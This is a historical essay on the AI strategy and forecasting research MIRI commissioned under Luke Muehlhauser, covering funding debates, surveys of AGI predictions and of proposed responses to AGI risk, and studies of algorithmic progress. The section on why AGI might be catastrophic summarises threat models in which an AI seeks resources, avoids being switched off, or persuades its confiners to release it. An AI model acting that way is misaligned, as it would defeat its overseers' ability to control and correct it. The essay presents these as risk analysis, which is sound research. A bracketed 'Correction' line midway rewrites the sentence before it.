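# The strategy and forecasting research MIRI commissioned under Luke Muehlhauser

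## What the research was meant to find out, and how MIRI paid for it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He handed the post to Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, on 1 June 2015, as Muehlhauser (2015) confirmed in the *June 2015 Newsletter*. In those years MIRI became a mathematical research group. It also wrote or commissioned studies of when people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do the full range of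 human intellectual work), how fast it might improve afterwards, what anyone could do about the risks, and whether early action against a distant danger has ever worked.

Muehlhauser sorted MIRI's research into three kinds. Strategic research covers how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Expository research means writing up what insiders already know or believe but have not explained clearly in print. Friendly AI research was MIRI's name for technical work on an AI that could improve itself and still keep humane values, and much of it consisted of turning philosophical puzzles into mathematical ones. In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Muehlhauser conceded that the line between strategy and exposition was fuzzy and that most of the writings he reviewed were partly both.

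### The case for paying for it

Muehlhauser argued for strategic research in a June 2012 post on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky had started. His main example came from nuclear engineering. WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor safety led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a serious accident by tracing the chains of smaller failures that could lead to one. It anticipated several features of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed. Muehlhauser thought patient analysis might do something similar for AI. He also listed strategic studies already under way and others that needed funding.

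A commenter objected that Rasmussen might look like a good forecaster only in hindsight. Many people make predictions, so after an accident someone's will match what happened. A donor in 2012 needed to know whether anyone could have identified the right analyst beforehand.

The history of the reactor study partly supports this objection. Critics attacked WASH-1400 for unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979, shortly before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident restored the study's reputation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. So the analysis was good, but the agency best placed to use it had just rejected part of it. Jonah Sinick later checked the example for one of the historical studies that MIRI commissioned. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety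 Study*, he judged it to have little relevance to AI, because many people were already worried about reactors, the problem was highly specific to one domain, and Rasmussen's team had made a huge number of small predictions, whereas AI strategists hoped to make a few large ones. The example is therefore decent evidence that engineers can foresee how a machine they understand will fail, but poor evidence about a machine that nobody has designed yet.

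In *Funding good research*, part of a series on how to purchase reductions in AI risk, Muehlhauser described a $20,000 grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for one introductory paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. The subject was technical, but Muehlhauser proposed the same approach for other topics, which was to choose a question, find a skilled academic, and pay for a paper in a respectable journal.

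Readers argued about the price. One pointed out that the American Educational Research Association gave up to $20,000 for a year's project and required only that the researcher submit an article to a journal, whether or not it was accepted. Another thought the price was low for Briggs, because one paper from a respected philosopher would get more attention than dozens from unknown writers. A third wanted MIRI to announce a topic and offer the money as a prize, to attract researchers it had never heard of. The same reader then suggested splitting the sum into a $10,000 grant and a $10,000 prize to see which produced better work.

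### A minority of the budget

Less than a year later, in April 2013, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. Muehlhauser still thought more strategic research would be very valuable if it was good. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, would spend nearly the whole year on it, and Yudkowsky had given it most of January to March. But strategic research would get only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons.

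The first reason was that good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because insiders had not written down most of their analysis. The second was that MIRI had a comparative advantage in technical work, where Yudkowsky had done more than anyone and a small workshop cost only about $5,000. The last was that technical work could more easily gain academic interest. Strategic papers on AI risk cross several disciplines, are necessarily speculative and rely on assumptions that other scholars may not share, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring why MIRI wants it solved. As evidence, Muehlhauser cited a comment that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had made on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

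Muehlhauser saw even less value in exposition. He doubted that more of the basic explanatory writing MIRI could easily buy would add much, because a survey of proposed responses to AGI risk was on the way and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence. Division of labor was also a consideration. In Open Philanthropy's October *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's side noted that strategic research had occupied the institute for much of its history and that other groups, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were now doing such work.

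### Wei Dai's objection

In September 2013, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and a frequent writer on AI strategy, challenged at length the claim that strategic insight is expensive. Dai thought MIRI was making almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser disputed that. He had begun his own series, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), he interviewed experts mostly about strategic questions, and MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years.

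Muehlhauser argued that new insights took a lot of work because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few colleagues had found most of the easy ones over the previous 15 years. Bostrom's book had taken many person-years and might contain nothing new to insiders. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI) and Katja Grace's follow-up report on algorithmic progress had also taken a great deal of effort. In Muehlhauser's view, these two works had produced no new strategic insight, but had set up the problem and shown what a much larger investigation would need to do.

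Dai answered that he found it fairly easy to write down his strategic thoughts, and that readers on LessWrong received them well. He asked why insiders had never published the same ideas if they already had them all. Muehlhauser replied that he had tried to get them written up. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed, except when he did the writing himself, and he had an organization to run. At strategy meetings, the staff still went over arguments that some of them had known for five years or more but nobody had written down.

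Dai took this as support for his view. He argued that if the insiders could not write down what they knew, everyone else would have to work it out again, and MIRI should encourage them with workshops and outside projects. Telling newcomers that they had to catch up with unpublished ideas would only discourage them. He added that private analysis was unreliable even for MIRI's own use, since no outsider could check it. This seems the strongest point either of them made, because a small group whose members agree with each other can't learn that it is wrong without outside checks.

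[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This was arguably the strongest point in the exchange, because a small group that agrees with itself has few other ways to learn that it is wrong."]

Muehlhauser also argued for doing technical work first because building something teaches lessons that analysis from a distance does not. He expected to learn from the mathematics how hard Friendly AI was, what kinds of researchers it needed and how much of it outsiders could do, but he admitted that the work had revealed very little of this so far. Dai thought this an expensive and possibly dangerous way to learn, because interesting technical papers would attract people who cared only about the technical problems, and some of them might end up advancing AGI. If MIRI later decided that the whole attempt was a mistake, Dai argued, it would have no way to stop them.

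Muehlhauser and Dai were partly discussing the cost of different things. Muehlhauser meant ideas that would be new to Bostrom or Shulman, while Dai meant ideas that the public could read and criticize. When Dai pointed out that the April strategy had played down exposition, Muehlhauser amended its text to say that he had meant only the kind MIRI could easily purchase. He also agreed to try publishing rougher work, and on 27 September he posted quick thoughts on intelligence amplification and Friendly AI. He later concluded that the experiment seemed to have failed, though one reader told him the post had been useful.

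### What a year of it produced

In February 2014 Muehlhauser reviewed what MIRI had published on strategy and exposition in 2013 and estimated how much staff time some of it had taken.

| Output in 2013 | Number | Staff time for a typical piece |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published by MIRI | 4 | no estimate |
| Papers aimed at journals | 4 | no estimate |
| Chapters in a peer-reviewed book | 4 | no estimate |
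| In-depth blog posts | 9 | 10 to 60 hours |
| Short blog posts | 14 | 5 to 25 hours |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | a few hours |

At those rates, the 23 blog posts together took between 160 and 890 hours. The table leaves out unpublished work, including more than 100 hours spent commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book.

Muehlhauser had five aims for this research, and web traffic was his only measurement for judging them. He wanted to test MIRI's assumptions against people who might disagree, but cheap, strong tests proved hard to find, and the year's work had weakly confirmed a few assumptions. He also wanted to learn things that would change what the institute did, but the gains were small. For instance, an interview about the limits of computer chips had slightly shifted his expectations about Moore's law. His third aim, making it easier for other researchers to contribute, would take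 years to show results. Yudkowsky's paper had made Grace's report possible, but MIRI had still had to commission the report. The fourth aim was to build relationships with experts, and the interviews did that. The last was to explain MIRI's views piece by piece, and his only evidence of success was links from other organizations and readers who told him that a post had clarified something.

He responded to the second of these results by accepting that strategic knowledge comes slowly. He wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 update on an important variable, such as the date of AGI. A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. It doubles the odds, so a belief held at 50% (odds of 1:1) rises to 67% (2:1), and one held at 10% (1:9) rises to about 18% (2:9). Three independent updates of this size, or thirty theses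 by his estimate, would raise the first belief from 50% to 89%.

The figure was a guess meant to convey difficulty. Muehlhauser thought the answer was important enough to justify spending that much, and he concluded that the field needed many more researchers.

He drew more modest lessons for MIRI itself. He concluded that interviews were the most efficient way to meet several of his aims, so he planned at least four a month, up from fewer than three. He also thought exposition was worth more per hour than new strategic research, because MIRI and its Oxford collaborators had a large backlog of finished thinking that nobody had explained. This brought him closer to Dai's view than he had been in April. He planned to ask intelligent critics what troubled them and write for those concerns, and to help promote Bostrom's book and prepare a reading guide to it. Because graduate students kept asking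 what they could work on, he also planned to publish descriptions of suitable projects. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser proposed one such study, a list of the concrete ways in which an AI that outperformed people in every cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs.

MIRI carried out its interview plan, publishing 54 interviews in 2014, but made them a lower priority halfway through the year because the returns seemed to be diminishing, as Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Strategic output fell, as he had intended. MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions that year, including large sums from the Thiel Foundation, from the programmer and entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and from fundraisers in which wealthy supporters such as Jaan Tallinn matched other people's gifts. By then MIRI would support strategic research only when a donor had earmarked money for it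 and it needed little management. Articles for AI Impacts, a project on the likely course and consequences of advanced AI, continued on those terms until the money ran out.

### Larger questions, longer reports

Muehlhauser left for a research job at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He had announced the move on 6 May in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015). GiveWell was then running a partnership with the foundation Good Ventures that grew into the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

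There he continued to pay researchers to answer large questions, but on a different scale. He and his colleagues called the resulting reports "worldview investigations". Each report examines a fundamental question fairly thoroughly, such as when people will build AGI or how hard it will be to align, and gives a tentative, quantitative best guess. He advised people attempting one to address the big question directly and commit to a number, even a poorly justified one that later work would revise. He also told them to show rough drafts to others early and to state plainly how confident they were and why.

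He had also come to doubt the value of short work. He wrote that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when well done, because they cannot be deep enough to persuade anyone or support later research. He learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work. The AI timelines reports among his examples total about 355,000 words, and his own report on consciousness about 145,000. A full-time year is roughly 2,000 hours, more than thirty times what MIRI spent on the longest of its typical blog posts in 2013. By this later standard, most of what MIRI published on strategy that year was too small to add much.

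One reader found the claim odd, since research normally advances through short papers that a community criticizes and combines. Muehlhauser's example of success, Saif Khan's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, was itself a series of separate papers. Muehlhauser granted that small pieces can add up, and said he had begun to see the whole case in Khan's work only around the eighth paper, about two years in. But he thought this almost never happens when different authors build on one another's minimal papers. In his view, it works when one person or team carries the context from each paper to the next, including everything that was never written down.

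## The surveys of AI predictions and of proposed responses to AI risk

Two of MIRI's longer strategic studies reviewed what other people had written. One collected predictions of when AGI would arrive, and the other proposals for preventing it from doing great harm.

### Ninety-five predictions

MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions about AI (AI Impacts 2015). They searched the literature systematically and found 257, the earliest from the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

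Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone named a year with 50% probability, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about something short of human-level AI or well beyond it, because the two kinds were about equally common. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

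Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this disagreement as evidence against the experts, because when people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training probably didn't produce those conclusions.

They also tested two popular theories about why such predictions go wrong. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it. The other theory is that people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is close enough to make their work sound relevant and far enough off that a failed prediction won't embarrass them during their careers. The data fit this theory better. Of the 62 predictions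 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing detectable to AGI forecasting, and that anyone using such predictions should greatly increase their uncertainty.

The comparison with failed predictions was always weak. It used only 15 cases, and it necessarily excluded the most distant predictions, since one made in 1965, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 47 years ahead. The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to have a worse problem.

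### The spreadsheet error

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found no column in the public data that recorded who was an expert. A column labeled "expert authority" recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. It seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts had said. It had exactly 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. They agreed that they had misread the column.

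The paper had partly compared people with themselves, because Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and others appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on a particular occasion. The dataset therefore doesn't support the finding that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Armstrong then divided the predictions into four groups by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
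|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups' predictions seem to differ. People trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps because they understood the subject better or because optimists choose to work on AGI. Armstrong still saw a preference for predicting AGI 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last, though it was mild among ordinary AI researchers.

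The 95 predictions were also not all independent. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) traced about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned-up and slightly enlarged version of the data to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also suspected a looser version of the twenty-year habit, in which someone with no idea when a technology will come might say 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident. By his rough reading, the median forecast date had moved about a year later with each year that passed.

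The error did not affect the paper's theoretical argument, which drew on psychological research into when experts perform well. Experts do best on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, and especially when they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting AGI had received that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning a known amount of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can forecast grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians rarely predicted when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. This assumes that AGI requires only grind, and few of them had argued that no new insight was needed.

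Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh followed up with *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They again found experts overconfident and preferred explicit models to unaided judgment.

### Muehlhauser's range

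In May 2013 Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* wrote that he expected machines to match people by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. Muehlhauser gave his own view on the timing in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which drew about 15,500 unique page views, more than any other strategic or expository page MIRI published that year.

He advised people not to be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years or more than 100. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion post on Bostrom's book, summarized his reasons, which were mostly that every available forecasting method was weak. Surveys probably reached too many optimists, and psychologists had found that experts do badly at this kind of task. Hardware trends were easy to extend, but AGI also needed software, which looked like the main obstacle and improved less smoothly. Large disruptions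 over several decades could also change the pace. Progress might slow if Moore's law ended, the easy discoveries ran out, or people decided that AI was too dangerous to develop. It might speed up if neuroscientists discovered how the brain produces general intelligence, or if investors found that small improvements in AI had become worth a lot of money.

The advice is hard to fault, partly because it is so unspecific. It rules out two kinds of overconfidence but gives no probability for any date, either between 2043 and 2113 or outside that range. Muehlhauser was more specific in 2015, when he gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years. He admitted that the numbers were unstable and that he might have said 15 to 90 on another day. But he was confident that no machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person within the next ten years. This part of his forecast held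 up, since no system met that standard by October 2025.

He also noticed that one of the disruptions he described had probably already begun when he wrote about it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had pointed out that several uses of AI had become commercially valuable, so even small improvements now attracted large investments. Russell estimated that industry had probably spent more on AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

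Surveys from this period also implied very different timelines depending on the question. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Those who replied, 29 according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. Most said a tenth of the way to human level or less. At that pace, the rest would take at least 180 years.

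### How the forecasts have fared

In the oldest known survey of AI predictions, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 when they expected human-level AI. Nearly all of them expected it to take more than 20 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That date was too early, but it was a reasonable guess for 1972. The answers were more cautious than early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism would suggest, though some researchers of the period were that optimistic.

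Later experts did fairly well on narrower questions. Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach particular milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what happened. The researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% intervals.

Since early 2025, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months generally took between six and 18.

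In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it passed that mark in April.

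Even a scenario that many people thought extreme was not far off. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

The largest forecasting error concerned insight. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when such an insight would come, but many readers of their paper would have expected it to come later than forecast.

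Todd's record covers test scores, revenue and similar measures over a short period. It does not settle when AGI will arrive, and forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The 2012 paper was often used to answer any prediction of AI within 20 years by pointing out that people always say that, and Todd's record counts against this use. Greater uncertainty should have made early dates more plausible as well as late ones. The record also fits the paper's point about feedback. Todd assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 might fade, and he misjudged how quickly test scores climb once they start to rise. After seeing the results, he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

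### Why AGI might be catastrophic

Sotala wrote the other review with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. An earlier draft listed Muehlhauser as a third author. MIRI published the report in 2013. That April, before publication, MIRI had cited it as a reason to spend less on explanatory writing. A journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), followed. The review draws on more than 250 references, according to the LessWrong announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*.

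They argue that AGI would be dangerous partly because it could do most kinds of work. Companies and armies would have strong reasons to hand over more and more decisions to it, and those that refused would fall behind. They also argue that an AGI could do harm without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system whose goals left out something people care about could end up competing with people.

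Speed would make this much harder to correct. If computers were already powerful when someone wrote the first AGI software, its owners could run many copies at once. AGIs might then design faster computers or improve their own intelligence, leading to the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky studied. The case for catastrophe is strongest if at least one of these processes is fast, because slower change would give people time to notice and fix mistakes.

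### Three places to put a safeguard

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by where the safeguard would sit: in society, around the AGI, or inside it.

Some writers thought society had no need to act, because AGI was either distant or harmless. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* rejected this, since a date that is hard to predict is not necessarily far away. Hanson and others hoped that AGIs would live under the same laws and markets as people. But laws protect the weak only while the strong have something to gain from obeying them, and a much more capable AGI might have nothing to gain.

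The authors were more favorable to regulating research, for example through review boards and funding for safety work. They doubted that enforcement would be easy, but countries had regulated other dangerous technologies, and they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes. They thought a permanent ban was unrealistic because they knew of no comparably versatile technology that the world had permanently abandoned. They also thought people might keep pace with AGI by enhancing their own minds or merging with machines, if the technology came in time.

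External constraints limit what an AGI can reach or do, regardless of its goals. The main proposal is confinement, which restricts its contact with the outside world. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered this useful for early systems but not a lasting solution. A system much smarter than the people confining it might persuade them to release it, and its owners would make more money by giving it more freedom. Another idea was to have AGIs police one another, but the policing AGIs would also have to be made safe.

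The remaining proposals concern the AGI's own design. The survey considered Asimov's laws of robotics and similar rules unpromising because human values are too complicated to fit into a few principles. An "oracle" that only answers questions would be easier to control, as would a system with modest, easily satisfied goals. The survey considered value learning more promising in the long term. In this approach, an AGI works out what people care about from evidence instead of following a list written by programmers. The survey also favored building AGIs that think somewhat as humans do, since they might share human values more readily.

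For the near term, they favored regulation, merging with machines, confinement, and designs that are easy to control from outside. For the long term, they favored value learning and human-like designs.

### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to regulate AI, though more mildly than review boards with the power to stop a project would. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California passed a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In January 2025, by contrast, President Trump revoked a federal order that made developers share safety test results.

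Developers use confinement, mainly to test models before release. They also sell the same models as agents that browse the internet and operate customers' computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this commercial pressure to weaken confinement. Early chatbots were rather like oracles, but companies moved to agents within a few years because agents are more useful. Merging with machines has played almost no part in responses to AI risk. Brain implants are still mostly experimental medical devices, and AI has improved far faster than they have.

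Value learning has the best claim to have been a good bet, although it took a form that the survey did not describe. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing. People then compare its answers, a second model learns their preferences from these comparisons, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts they will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train a general language model to follow instructions. The method teaches a model what its raters approve of, which may differ from what they value, especially when they can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

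Language models could discuss human values in some detail before anyone trusted them to act alone, whereas in 2013 it was natural to assume that programmers would have to give an AGI its goals in code before it understood much about people. Written principles, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had rated poorly, have even come back into use, since a developer can now state them in ordinary English and train a model to follow them. A model can understand such a principle and still not act on it, so the problem of specifying values has partly been replaced by the problem of making sure that training instills them.

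## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

MIRI also wanted to know what would happen once AGI existed. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had predicted an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the idea into a question about returns on investment: if an AI uses a gain in intelligence to improve itself again, how much further improvement does it get?

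### Three possible answers

Yudkowsky illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

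An AI with the equivalent of k below one would soon stop improving, because each gain would take exponentially more work than the last. If k were slightly above one, AI would gradually speed up the world economy until it doubled every one to twelve months, a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributed to Hanson. If k were far above one, a single AI might rewrite its own software, get hold of more computers and leave everyone else behind before they could react. Yudkowsky thought this the most likely outcome.

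Past growth has followed very different patterns. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to raise its rating by equal steps, which suggests poor returns. But better software has also helped much. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The human cortex is roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky thought humans got more than four times the practical benefit. In science, by contrast, he suspected that exponentially growing effort had produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year.

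He wanted a model of causes, and did not want people to pick whichever of these curves they liked and apply it to AI. For chess, such a model would describe how programs improve with computing power and with the time programmers spend on them. Someone could then ask what happens when the programmers themselves get faster.

Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe the numbers, since physical limits would intervene, but he did think that faster researchers should make progress faster than the historical trend.

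He estimated that a proper model would take at least a PhD thesis, and perhaps several researchers. The model would also need data, and MIRI commissioned Grace, then a visiting researcher, to collect some.

### What Grace measured

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) examined how quickly existing algorithms had improved, because an AGI's intelligence would come from its algorithms. If algorithms reliably became twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Smooth progress would make the explosion easier to predict, while large jumps would make it more abrupt and might let a small group with one lucky insight gain a lasting lead.

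These inferences are loose. Grace pointed out that AGIs might be better researchers than people and would probably attract far more investment, so progress could speed up. A smooth record also doesn't rule out a sudden change. Fermi's nuclear pile behaved smoothly as his team added uranium, until each fission caused more than one further fission on average and the chain reaction began to grow on its own.

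Her basic method was to measure the total improvement in performance and subtract a rough estimate of the contribution from better hardware. She trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards, because people who want to illustrate progress tend to choose cases where it was fast.

Her most detailed data came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which programs look for values that make a logical formula true. She took 189 problems, some from industry and some handcrafted, that had appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. For each problem, she divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one. She averaged these ratios so a few very slow problems would not dominate the result.

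The average was 0.65, so the problems took 35% less time after two years. If r is the fraction of the time that remains after one year, then r² = 0.65 and r = √0.65 ≈ 0.81. Solving time therefore fell by about 19% a year.

In her summary, however, Grace put the improvement at 5–15% a year. Randomly generated problems improved by 12% a year at the quicker end and 29% at the slower end. That range is probably too low, because it includes only the lowest of her three figures for the whole period and she believed that her averaging method understated progress.

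The competitions show why she distrusted handpicked examples. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had collected problems to illustrate how much solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Solving it became more than five times faster each year, on average, although some of the gain may have come from better computers.

### The contribution of algorithms

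| Domain | Improvement | Role of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 19% less time a year (5–15% in the summary) | most of it, on similar hardware |
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year over four decades | about half |
| Go | about one stone a year over three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | about 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulation | varied | about half |
| Mixed integer programming | speed roughly doubled each year | apparently all, on fixed hardware |
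| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | no estimate |

In Go, a stone is a one-move head start for the weaker player. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which means algorithms had supplied between a third and a half of the total. Progress also seemed fairly smooth over periods of several years, though individual years varied a lot. In chess, however, nearly all the improvement after 2006 seemed to come in one jump around 2008.

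The evidence for the 50–100% range is weaker than it appears. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, integer programming improved about twice as fast as hardware, well above the range. SAT solvers improved about 60% as fast as hardware if their rate was 19% a year, but less than half as fast at the rates in the summary. The chess estimate is also uncertain. Grace collected figures for how much doubling processor speed adds to a program's rating, and they ranged from almost nothing to about 60 points. At one doubling every two years, faster hardware would explain between almost none and 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

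Some of the most impressive figures also came from people who had an incentive to choose them. For example, the chart of progress in physics simulation appeared in a report that argued for funding such simulations.

### A larger sample

Grace warned that areas with good data might not be typical, and that easily measured performance probably improves faster than the qualities people care about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one reader thought she had chosen the domains largely because their data were the easiest to get. That was a sensible way to begin, but it left open how far her results applied to other domains.

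Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used a much larger sample. They traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of methods that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. About half the families had barely improved on their first method. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because a new method made a previously infeasible calculation practical.

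The results depended heavily on the size of the problem. If an old method takes n steps and a new one takes log₂ n, the new method is twice as fast when n is 4 (two steps instead of four) and four times as fast when n is 16. For problems with a thousand data points, only 18% of the algorithm families had improved faster than hardware. The share was 30% at a million data points and 43% at a billion.

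Grace's range is therefore a poor guide to any particular field. It falls between two large groups of algorithms, those that hardly improved and those that improved far more than hardware. Sherry and Thompson warned that estimates from a few case studies were unlikely to represent algorithms in general.

Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace had found fairly smooth curves. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson counted a new method only if it reduced the number of steps needed in the worst case as problems grew very large. Grace measured the performance of working programs, which also improve when programmers make many small adjustments. Anyone estimating how abruptly AI might improve needs to know which kind of progress matters more, and neither study is enough to determine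 that.

Grace continued to study jumps at AI Impacts, which by April 2020 had extended its search for unusually sudden progress to 37 technological trends. AI Impacts did less to update her original measurements. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence" and adds that the project had not recently examined the subject carefully.

### Machine learning speeds up

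Grace's finding about machine learning has held up worst. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that vision and language software usually plateaued well below human ability, after which gains were slow and difficult. The accuracy of programs that analyze the grammar of sentences, for instance, had risen only from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates for transcribing conversations were leveling off at 20–50%. By 2016, Microsoft researchers had reduced the error rate on recorded telephone calls to about 6%.

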